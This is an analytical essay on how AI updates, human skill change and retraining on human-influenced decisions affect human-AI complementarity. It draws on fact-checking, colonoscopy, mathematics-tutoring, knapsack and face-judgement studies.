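Even this assumes that the user keeps comparing the AI's answers with the outcomes. Someone who has stopped reading its advice on unusual cases won't discover that it has become good at them, so the improvement can go unused indefinitely. New errors on routine cases, by contrast, cause mistakes that may come to light.

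How often an AI is updated matters as much as how much each update changes it. Mohanty and colleagues cite a count of 149 new foundation models (large general-purpose models) released in 2023, but that count doesn't show how often the model behind a particular product changed. Hatherley describes schedules ranging from occasional repairs to continuous updating, in which a system keeps learning from new data. Users of a continuously updated system may have no stable version to learn. If hospitals update their copies of a system separately, the copies can also come to behave differently, so a doctor who works at two hospitals may need a separate mental model for each copy.

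Regressions are harder to measure in language models because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently each time, its compatibility score with itself is only 0.9. A developer comparing two versions should also run the old version twice, to see how many of the apparent new errors are due to chance. An average over many kinds of work can also hide a serious regression on one of them, as it does for one group of patients in the doctor's example.

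### Whether compatibility is worth its cost

Compatibility may preserve old errors and slow progress. Penalising new errors makes the model concentrate on cases the old version already got right, which can leave other errors uncorrected, though it doesn't directly reward the model for repeating them, as imitating the old version would. Hatherley adds that compatibility may limit how well an update can deal with dataset shift. For example, after parliament raises the income limit for a benefit, many of the old AI's refusals are no longer correct. A developer would have to calculate the penalty from decisions made under the new rules, or the penalty would teach the new AI to keep refusing people who now qualify.

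The objection is strongest when a version will stay in use for a long time. Suppose a different update makes the AI right on 93% of routine cases and 95% of unusual ones. The team's accuracy falls from 92% to 90.4% while the user keeps the old beliefs about the AI, then rises to 93.4% once the user follows it on every case. If the developer had insisted on no new errors and instead produced a version that was right on 95% of routine cases and 75% of unusual ones, the team would have stayed at 92%. It would have avoided a temporary loss of 1.6 points but missed a lasting gain of 1.4 points.

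Relearning over 500 cases would cause about 8 extra mistakes, and the team would need roughly another 570 cases to make up for them. At 20 cases a day, the update would start to reduce the total number of mistakes after about 11 weeks, or about a week if the user learned every outcome. Compatibility is therefore most valuable where updates are frequent and feedback is scarce. In this example, decisions after relearning are more accurate than before the update, but complementarity is lost because the human no longer adds anything to the AI.

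Developers could instead help people relearn faster. If a notice convinces the doctor that there is an even chance the AI is now 95% accurate on unusual cases, she needs to see it get only one such case right to be justified in following it on the others. Without the notice, she would need to learn the outcomes of about 10. But developers have to specify in the notice where the AI has changed. If they tell the doctor only that the new version is 3 percentage points more accurate, she might check its answers even less.

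Hatherley discusses "update cards" that would list changes in an AI's performance, limitations and error boundary. He doubts that they would help much, because they describe the model in general and don't explain why it now gives a different answer for a particular patient. He calls users' lack of understanding of such changes "update opacity". Ordinary explanations don't remove it, since they describe only the current version, and explanations that compare two versions may be inaccurate or give users too much to read. But a doctor could avoid the new errors without understanding the model's reasoning if she were told, for example, to check its predictions for elderly patients. The more serious problem is that new errors may follow no pattern that people can describe to her.

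Bansal and colleagues raise the same difficulty about retraining users and add that experts may not have time for a new course after every update. They see retraining and compatibility as complementary, since a more compatible update leaves people less to relearn.

Running the old and new versions side by side would make new errors easier to find. On yes-or-no questions, every new error is a case where the versions disagree. In the two-region illustration, the version with 90% and 95% accuracy would disagree with the old one on 11% to 21% of cases. Someone would still have to establish the right answers, which can be difficult even for experts. Hatherley points out that medicine has no universally agreed definition of sepsis or diagnostic test for it, so a hospital may be unable to tell which version was right.

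An organisation might also keep both versions. In the illustration, using the old AI on routine cases and the new one on unusual cases would score 95%, more than the human can achieve with either version alone. Given a similar choice, users of Civil War Photo Sleuth preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for the remaining 19. However, keeping an old version costs money, and a customer can do it only if the supplier allows it.

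Staged release, in which some staff start using the new version before others, can show how an update affects the whole team. A standard statistical test would need about 880 cases with known outcomes for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 92% to 88%. The trial also has to last longer than the relearning period. In the update with 93% and 95%, an organisation that looked only at the first few weeks would see team accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 92% under the old version, and reject an update that would eventually have raised it to 93.4%.

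## How human skill changes with practice and with AI use

Even if a hospital postpones an update to its AI, its staff's skills will change. Practice may make staff good enough to need less help, but relying on the AI may also leave them less able to do the job without it.

### Three waves of fact-checking

The Google DeepMind experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* are the most direct test of how complementarity changes as people's skill changes. Crowdworkers judged whether 1,918 sentences were factually accurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth.

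The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced. The researchers had trained it to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, quote evidence and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual raters working without it in the first wave were right 75.1% of the time.

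The researchers combined the AI and the raters by deferral, a rule that sends each case to one or the other. The raters decided the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI decided the rest. On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The combination scored 89.3% overall, a complementarity gap of 1.6 points.

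In the second wave, the researchers compared nine forms of AI help with no help on these uncertain sentences, using different raters for each. Unaided raters were right on 67.3% of the sentences. Those who saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it picked as evidence were right on 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a significant improvement.

Showing people only the evidence worked best because it helped them when the AI's verdict was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better on the sentences the AI had judged correctly (86%, against 71.3% without help), but the additional information misled them on the others. The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw only the evidence, and taking majority votes raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

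By the third wave, raters had practised on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and unaided individuals had reached the 82.7% mentioned earlier. The AI alone reached 87.7%, and the table shows how it did when combined with the raters' majority vote.

| Wave | What raters saw on uncertain sentences | Combined accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No AI help | 89.3% | +1.6 |
| Extra round after the second | Evidence | 91.3% | +3.6 |
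| Third | No AI help | 90.3% | +2.6 |
| Third | Evidence | 90.5% | +2.8 |
| Third | Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% | +1.6 |
| Third | Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% | +1.2 |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference (p = .647, in a test that used majority votes and a slightly higher confidence threshold). Showing raters everything now lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. Deferral still outperformed both the raters alone and the AI alone.

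### Why deferral lasted longer than advice

Deferring uncertain cases to people helps as long as they judge those cases better than the AI does, so it becomes more useful as they improve. Advice from the AI helps only if it gives people something they would otherwise have missed. A well-chosen quotation is useful to a beginner, who may not know where to look for a reliable source, but a practised fact-checker would probably have found it anyway.

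The same advice can become more harmful as people improve. Suppose a rater adopts the AI's verdict on three uncertain sentences in ten, whether or not it is right. The AI is right on 60.5% of these sentences. A rater who would score 67.3% alone drops to 65.3%, and one who would score 74.1% drops to 70.0%. The better rater loses about twice as much because the AI's verdicts replace more accurate judgments.

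The second figure matches the third-wave result, but the first doesn't match the second wave, in which raters who saw everything did slightly better than raters who had no help. The raters who saw everything must have got something useful from the AI's output, or have been somewhat selective about when to follow it. So practice may have reduced what raters could learn from the output without making them much less willing to follow it.

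The AI stayed the same throughout, which favoured deferral. The third-wave majority vote was right on about 78% of the 280 sentences, a figure worked out from the overall scores. If an update made the AI equally accurate on those sentences, handing them to people would no longer improve the result. The gains from deferral are therefore more likely to shrink as the AI improves, and the gains from advice as the person improves.

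The 62% confidence threshold also still did well in the third wave, where it gave 90.3%, compared with 90.4% for the best threshold for unaided raters. The researchers had picked 62% because it did well in the first wave, and they hadn't tested it on separate sentences, which may have inflated the first result. The third wave is some evidence that the threshold works on new ratings, but only of the same sentences.

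### Whether the raters really improved

The three waves drew on one pool of crowdworkers, but the researchers didn't follow individuals from one wave to the next, so the average score could have risen without anyone learning. For example, if half of the first-wave raters scored 67.5% and the other half 82.7%, the average would be 75.1%. If the weaker half then left, the average would rise to 82.7%.

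Raters could also search the web, so better search engines, or chatbots that some raters consulted, might have raised "unaided" scores. Greater effort seems a less likely explanation. In a separate test, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Unaided accuracy on the uncertain sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which was not significant.

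The improvement is less clear in the majority votes. The paper gives the accuracy of the first-wave majority vote as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another, and that of the third wave as 85.8%. If the higher first-wave figure is right, the group's accuracy hardly improved. However, the first wave had an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and the third only 3.61, and a vote among fewer people is usually less accurate.

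The researchers compared the 91.3% score with the 89.3% from unaided raters in the first wave. Practice may explain part of the difference, as they acknowledge, because they had opened the later round to everyone who had taken part before. The drop from 91.3% to 90.5% with evidence in the third wave doesn't show a decline, because there were fewer ratings to combine.

The researchers launched all four conditions of the third wave at the same time, so comparisons between them don't depend on why the raters were better. With these raters, evidence added nothing and the full output did harm. A company would face the same problem whether its fact-checkers had learned or its weaker ones had left.

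### Students who practised with a chatbot

The fact-checkers appear to have gained skill, but people can learn less when an AI does part of the work. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum.

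Students began each session with practice problems on material they had already covered in class. All of them had their notes and textbook, and two of the three groups also had a chatbot built on GPT-4. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface. The other used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave hints instead of direct answers.

Students with either chatbot did better than the control group while they could use it. When the GPT Base group worked without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had a chatbot. The safeguards in GPT Tutor almost eliminated this loss. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a crutch.

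Heydari points out that testing people after taking an AI away shows what they can do now, not what they would have learned without it. Bastani and colleagues could estimate both because they randomly assigned students to groups, including a control group. This makes their result easier to interpret than most findings about skill. The students learned less than they might have, but this doesn't show that an expert would lose an established skill.

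GPT Tutor, like the evidence-only help for fact-checkers, leaves the final step to the person. The DeepMind researchers didn't test whether fact-checkers who saw only evidence also learned more than those who saw verdicts, though they suggest building assistants that teach raters.

### Endoscopists on days without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who were already skilled at colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

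Four Polish centres began using such an AI in late 2021, in a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing the three months before its introduction with the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

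After AI was introduced, the adenoma detection rate in examinations done without it fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The difference of 6 points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

Scientific American reports that Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in health care, sees the Polish study's findings as a sign that even highly skilled professionals may get worse as they come to depend on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, is more cautious. Its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling, and it lists changes over time, a different mix of patients and seasonal differences as other possible explanations for the findings.

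Those explanations have some support, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The doctors may also have been more tired or hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

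Examinations with AI in the second period had a detection rate of 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before doctors began using AI. The lower rates in the second period could mean either that the new patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors had become less vigilant. Less vigilance could lower the rate even with AI, because the AI can mark only what the doctor brings into view.

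The doctors also found adenomas less often with the AI than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. This complicates a common reply to worries about deskilling. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with scientists' comments, imagines some people dismissing those worries by asking "who cares if more cancer is identified".

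The fall also varied widely between doctors and centres. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, though the men's drop could easily be chance. The centre with the highest rate beforehand had the largest fall, about 12 points. A very high rate over three months is partly luck, so some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

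If the decline was real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors still did at least 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not many fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that people who get used to an AI become less motivated and focused, and feel less responsible, when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the AI was on.

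A change in attention would also fit the short three-month period. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors wouldn't have changed much in that time for unrelated reasons, because the skills of such experienced people are unlikely to shift so quickly. The same argument makes it hard to believe that the AI destroyed those skills in three months. A habit of looking less carefully could develop much faster, and might also disappear faster.

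### A longer trial in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study ran from late 2021 to mid-2025 and covered 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

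| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The inexperienced group's average detection rate kept more than half of its gain in the last phase only because the doctors who found more polyps did most of the colonoscopies. Three of the seven doctors, all of whom had started with below-average rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase. If every inexperienced doctor had kept their original rate, the group's rate in the last phase would have been 35.8%. The same kind of selection could explain part of the rise among the fact-checkers, but for the doctors the individual figures show it.

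Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because they tested doctors when they no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, deskilling might fade once people stop using the AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on it. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some found its sound signal disturbing.

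The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using the AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before (the 95% confidence interval). At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as much as in Poland. The Norwegian trial found no sign of lasting harm but was too small to rule it out.

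The inexperienced doctors' results are hard to interpret mainly because these doctors did their last-phase colonoscopies about a year and a half, on average, after their first-phase ones, and doctors at that stage normally keep learning. A flat result could therefore hide a loss of skill from using the AI. A group of similar doctors who never used the AI would have shown how much improvement to expect without it.

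Pedersen and colleagues describe the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The randomised trials pooled in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) can't supply the missing evidence, because none of them tested doctors in a later period without AI.

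Whether an AI builds or weakens a skill may depend on what it does for the person. *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time with Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors became better at judging the type of polyp they were looking at. An AI for this task gives an opinion on a polyp the doctor has already found, so the doctor can compare judgments and learn, whereas an AI that finds polyps takes over some of the searching. But the study analysed records from one centre over four and a half years, so it is hard to tell whether the doctors improved by learning from the AI or through ordinary experience.

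### Skills the team no longer uses

None of these colonoscopy studies tested complementarity, because the AI can't carry out an examination alone. But the two-region illustration shows how a loss of skill could threaten it. In that illustration, the AI decides the routine cases, so the person stops practising on them. If the person's accuracy falls from 80% to 65% on routine cases but stays at 80% on unusual ones, the team still scores 92%, so the loss doesn't show in its results.

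Suppose the AI's accuracy on routine cases then falls from 95% to 70%, as in the earlier example of an invisible shift. A person who had kept their skill could take over every case and score 80%. This person would score only 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 80 = 68%, less than the 72% the team would get by still relying on the AI for routine cases. Deferral keeps people in practice on the cases they handle, but it can leave them unable to take over the rest.

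### When to teach and when to accommodate

An AI could instead help people in a way that builds their skill, but this may make their decisions less accurate while they learn. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models this trade-off. In its example, a doctor orders the tests that an algorithm recommends and uses the results to assess a patient's risk of infection. The algorithm has correct information about what each result means, but the doctor, who may misinterpret the results, makes the final assessment.

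The true outcome is a weighted sum of the test results:

y = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ.

Each result xᵢ has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and is independent of the others. The weight aᵢ measures how informative test i is. The doctor uses their own weight hᵢ for each test they see, and ignores tests they don't see. If the doctor has the constant c right, their expected squared error is

the sum of (aᵢ − hᵢ)² over the tests shown + the sum of aᵢ² over the tests not shown.

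For a single patient, showing the doctor a test therefore helps only if (aᵢ − hᵢ)² is smaller than aᵢ², meaning that the doctor's misunderstanding of the test causes less error than not seeing it would.

Noti and colleagues give an example of a doctor with three tests. The doctor understands the second perfectly, slightly overrates the third and greatly overrates the first, which is the most informative.

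| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if shown | Error if not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

For one patient, the algorithm should recommend only tests 2 and 3, which gives an error of 0.0925. Recommending all three gives an error of 0.2525, which is worse than the 0.14 the doctor would get with no tests.

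Suppose the doctor now learns the correct weight of a test after using it once. If the algorithm always recommends all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for everyone after that. If it recommends only tests 2 and 3, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor never learns to read test 1, the best test. Leaving out test 1 gives a lower total error over two patients, but including it does better over three or more.

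The algorithm's choice depends on its patience δ, the weight it gives to each patient's error relative to the previous patient's. If the doctor learns fast, teaching test 1 is worthwhile when 0.25 is less than 0.09/(1 − δ), so δ must exceed 0.64. By the same calculation, δ must be higher for doctors who correct only part of their mistake each time they use the test.

| How much of the remaining mistake each use corrects | Patients needed before teaching pays off | Patience needed |
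|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3 | 0.64 |
| Half | 4 | 0.70 |
| A tenth | 14 | 0.90 |

Noti and colleagues prove that these patterns hold generally. An algorithm chooses more informative tests when it is more patient or works with a better learner. With enough patience, it always chooses the most informative set it is allowed to recommend.

The paper also proves that the algorithm can do as well as possible by recommending the same tests from the first patient to the last. This is surprising, because a human teacher would often start with easy material. But in the model, the doctor learns about a test only by using it, so postponing a difficult test doesn't make it easier to learn and only delays the benefit if the test is worth teaching. Real skills often build on one another, so a gradual curriculum may work better in practice.

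Noti and colleagues model augmentation, not complementarity. They mostly assume that the algorithm has all the true weights, so a doctor who learns everything it can teach will only match it. Their model suits jobs in which law or ethics requires a person to make the decision. To build complementarity, an AI would have to help people get better at the cases it handles badly, and it may not have enough information about those cases to do so.

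The model also assumes that people eventually learn the truth about any test they keep using, and that they never forget it. The Turkish students' results show that using something repeatedly doesn't guarantee learning, especially if it supplies the answers. Forgetting would make teaching more demanding, because the doctor would have to keep practising.

A lesson must also remain true for long enough for its benefits to outweigh the mistakes people make while learning it. The patience δ can also stand for the chance that what the doctor has learned about the test will still hold for the next patient. For a doctor who corrects a tenth of the mistake each time, teaching makes sense only if the lesson will hold for about ten patients on average, counting the first. This condition is easy to meet for a blood test whose meaning stays the same for years. It is much harder to meet for a lesson about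 a rare type of case on which the AI makes errors, because the supplier may replace the AI before ten such cases arrive.

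## When the AI learns from the people it advises

The decisions people make with an AI's help often become training data for its replacement. A hospital rarely knows the true diagnosis of every patient, so it may train its new AI on the diagnoses its doctors recorded after seeing the old AI's advice. The new AI then advises the same doctors, and their next diagnoses train the version after that.

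*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant more interest because a model predicts default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. In the hospital, the AI may change only what the doctor records, not whether the patient has pneumonia. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyses this second situation, in which the truth stays fixed but the training labels move towards or away from it.

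### Where repeated retraining leads

The organisation in their model never learns the true answers. In each round, it trains a new AI to match the decisions people made in the previous round. Sühr and colleagues first assume that this works perfectly, so the new AI is exactly as accurate as the previous team. The rest depends on how accurate people are when they use an AI of a given quality. Let q be the AI's accuracy and f(q) the accuracy of a team that uses it. Then

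q(next round) = f(q).

Accuracy stops changing at a stable point, where f(q) = q. There the team is exactly as accurate as the AI, so there is no complementarity. If people improve on every AI they are given, accuracy never falls from one round to the next and eventually settles. It also settles if they make every AI's answers worse, but in that case it never rises.

Suppose the human alone is right 80% of the time, and the team's accuracy is always halfway between the AI's accuracy and 90%.

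| Round | AI alone | Team | Advantage over the AI | Complementarity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | +10 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 85% | +5 | +5 |
| 3 | 85% | 87.5% | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 88.75% | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Stable point | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, the team is only as accurate as the human alone. Complementarity appears in the second round, then fades as the AI learns what people had been contributing. This matters little to the organisation, because the AI alone ends up more accurate than any earlier team.

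The same rule can also make a good AI worse. Suppose the hospital starts with an AI that is right 96% of the time because a supplier trained it on confirmed diagnoses. Doctors overrule too many of its correct answers, which brings the team's accuracy down to 93%. After retraining, the AI is also at 93% and the team is at 91.5%, and both keep falling towards 90%. Doctors might overrule correct answers because they double count evidence they share with the AI, a mistake that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models. If the hospital didn't retrain the AI, it could recover the lost accuracy by telling doctors to follow the AI's answers. After a few rounds of retraining, that works only if the hospital kept a copy of the original AI.

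The hospital couldn't tell from its own records whether accuracy was rising or falling, because in both cases each new AI matches the previous round's decisions perfectly. Accuracy may also have several stable points. If people improve any AI that is more than 75% accurate but make weaker ones worse, an AI that starts at 76% gets better and one that starts at 74% gets worse. If they accept every answer, any level of accuracy is stable, because each new AI learns only from the previous one's answers.

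Complementarity disappears only if we assume that each new AI learns perfectly from the team's decisions. If each new AI is instead 2 points less accurate than the decisions it learned from, the AI in the illustration settles at 86% and the team at 88%, so the gap lasts. Sühr and colleagues treat perfect and imperfect learning as analogous because both lead to a stable point, but the AI and the team are equally accurate at that point only when learning is perfect.

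The AI is likely to learn imperfectly when people have information it lacks. A radiologist may change a diagnosis after talking to the patient, and an AI that sees only the scan can't learn to copy that change reliably. Retraining should therefore erode the advantage people get from the conversation less than the advantage they get from reading the same scan differently. An AI may also become more accurate than the decisions it learned from, by averaging out people's scattered mistakes. If each retraining makes it 2 points more accurate than those decisions, the AI settles at 94% and the team at 92%, so the team stays less accurate than the AI alone.

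The illustration also keeps f the same in every round. In practice, people may gain skill, as in the model by Noti and colleagues, and each retraining can introduce errors they don't expect.

### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues used the knapsack problem to study how people respond to AIs of different quality. Participants try to choose the items with the highest total value that fit within a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could score each answer as a percentage of the best possible value. Each of the 1,408 participants had ten problems with 18 items, and three minutes per problem. The analysis covers 1,289 participants. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from one of six AIs, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

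People without an AI scored 90.9%. Those with the weakest AI scored 89.4%, far above the AI's own 72% and not significantly below people working alone. Those with the best AI scored 92.6%, about half a point above that AI's own score, but this difference wasn't significant either. Sühr and colleagues therefore place a stable point at about 92%.

Complementarity appeared between these extremes. People helped by an AI that scored 88% did better than the AI, and about 1.5 points better than unaided people after adjusting for the time they spent. If retraining copied people's answers perfectly, the weakest AI would score 89.4% after one retraining, and people using it could then overtake unaided people.

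Participants could have done better by always submitting whichever was worth more, their own selection or the AI's suggestion, since the screen showed both values. They often didn't, and the resulting loss grew as the AI improved. People followed better AIs more often, but when they rejected a suggestion from a better AI, they were more likely to submit something worse. If they had always picked the better solution, the stable point would have been higher.

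Paying for performance made no detectable difference to people working without an AI. They scored 89.7% with no bonus, and between 88.6% and 90% with a bonus of 2p, 10p or 20p for every percentage point above 70%. The researchers didn't vary the bonus for people who had an AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether money would have made them compare the two totals more carefully.

The researchers did not run the loop. They trained all six AIs on optimal solutions, not on participants' answers, and inferred the path by joining six points with straight lines. The result also depends on the measure: when they counted only perfect solutions, which unaided people found about 20% of the time, people improved on all six AIs, so there was no stable point in the range tested. Knapsack problems may also make people look unusually good at improving on a weak AI's suggestions, since anyone can see when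 a suggestion has a low total, whereas a doctor has no such number to reveal a wrong diagnosis.

### How bias passes between people and AI

Retraining an AI on people's answers can reduce scattered errors while increasing errors that lean in one direction. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers was right slightly more often than the participants (66% against 63%), but it answered "sad" 65% of the time.

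A network that can't predict the right answer can still match more of its training labels by favouring the more common one. When researchers trained a network on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. The bias stayed at 3 points when they used almost perfect labels with the same imbalance.

Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. Before they saw any of its answers, practice had removed their initial bias, and they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time on average. In the last of six blocks with the network, this rose to 61.4%. They judged each set before seeing the network's answer, so they weren't simply copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those working with the network.

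The bias was stronger partly because the network's answers were more one-sided than people's, and partly because participants knew the answers came from an AI. In a separate task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate, and a biased one made them more biased. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both influenced them equally.

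Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the network on the second group's answers, and they don't know how long the bias lasts. But even one round of the loop threatens complementarity, because people's unaided accuracy may fall and their errors become more like the AI's. Heydari raises a similar possibility, that repeated delegation makes the members' expertise more alike.

The effect appears in hiring as well as in judging faces. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes experiments in which people working with a moderately biased hiring system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. Errors can also pass from a person to an AI within a single conversation, before any retraining. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports experiments in which giving a physician more authority could make a language model more likely to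 adopt that physician's wrong answer. If a hospital then treats their agreement as confirmation, it counts the physician's opinion twice.

This problem can occur even when decisions improve overall. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks related to overseeing AI. People with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. A new AI trained on their decisions would have more correct labels to learn from, but fewer corrections of its predecessor's mistakes.

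### What independent answers would change

An organisation that tests its AI against decisions the AI has influenced will overestimate its accuracy. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to label the themes in quotations from community conversations, such as mistrust of vaccines. They scored GPT-4's labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right labels without adding wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided people and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. The task is subjective, so some suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would otherwise have missed, but we can't tell how many from the higher score.

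Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts verify diagnoses, or following patients up to see whether the diagnosis was right. An organisation that only wants to know whether people are improving on the AI need not check many cases. On yes-or-no questions, it can check only cases where the team and the AI disagree, because exactly one of them is right in each. If they disagree on 15% of cases and the team is right in two thirds of those, the team has the 5-point advantage from the second round of the illustration. Checking about 70 disagreements would give an 80% chance of detecting that advantage.

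Checking only disagreements would miss errors the team and the AI share. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which proposes training clinical AI on cases where clinicians override it, describes how such errors could arise. Suppose an organisation has taught its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiology. The clinicians reject the AI's referral suggestions, so it learns to make fewer. Patients who need a cardiologist then get worse, and no one connects this to the missing referrals. To catch the problem, the organisation would have to monitor the recommendations its AI has stopped making and test them on cases with known answers.

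Checking what happened later doesn't help when the prediction affected the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak discuss models that estimate a patient's risk of death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted risk is high, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct. Decisions that people make without the AI avoid this problem, but they aren't a perfect substitute for the truth, since participants in Glickman and Sharot's study carried the AI's bias into judgments they made on their own.

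In theory, a small share of independent data can be enough to bring a model closer to the real distribution. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses language models trained on a mixture of real data and text from the previous model. If a tenth of the data in each round is real, the model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by a tenth per round and halves in about seven rounds. Keeping all the old data makes the distance shrink much more slowly, because each round's fresh data are a shrinking part of the total. By Hardt's formula, halving the distance would then take about 1,500 rounds if the original dataset was the size of one round's additions.

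This result may not carry over to an AI that gives advice. Hardt assumes that the data a model generates reflect all its probabilities, so an answer to which it gives a 10% probability makes up 10% of those data. An adviser usually shows only its most likely answer. If that answer is wrong for some kind of case, staff accept it, and auditors correct a tenth of the new labels, the other nine tenths will still be wrong. The next AI and every later one will learn the same wrong answer unless the organisation gives the audited labels much more weight or trains only on them.

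The necessary share of reference data may also be larger when people choose among several outputs. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) proves that retraining settles at a unique point if more than (K − 1)/K of the data come from a reference source, where K is the number of outputs people compare. With four outputs, that is more than three quarters. Retraining might still settle with a smaller share, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

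An organisation can limit this feedback loop only if it knows which of its records the AI has influenced. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging those records and pausing retraining when there are too many of them, but reports that no system in routine use is known to do this. Clinicians might also see the tags as surveillance.

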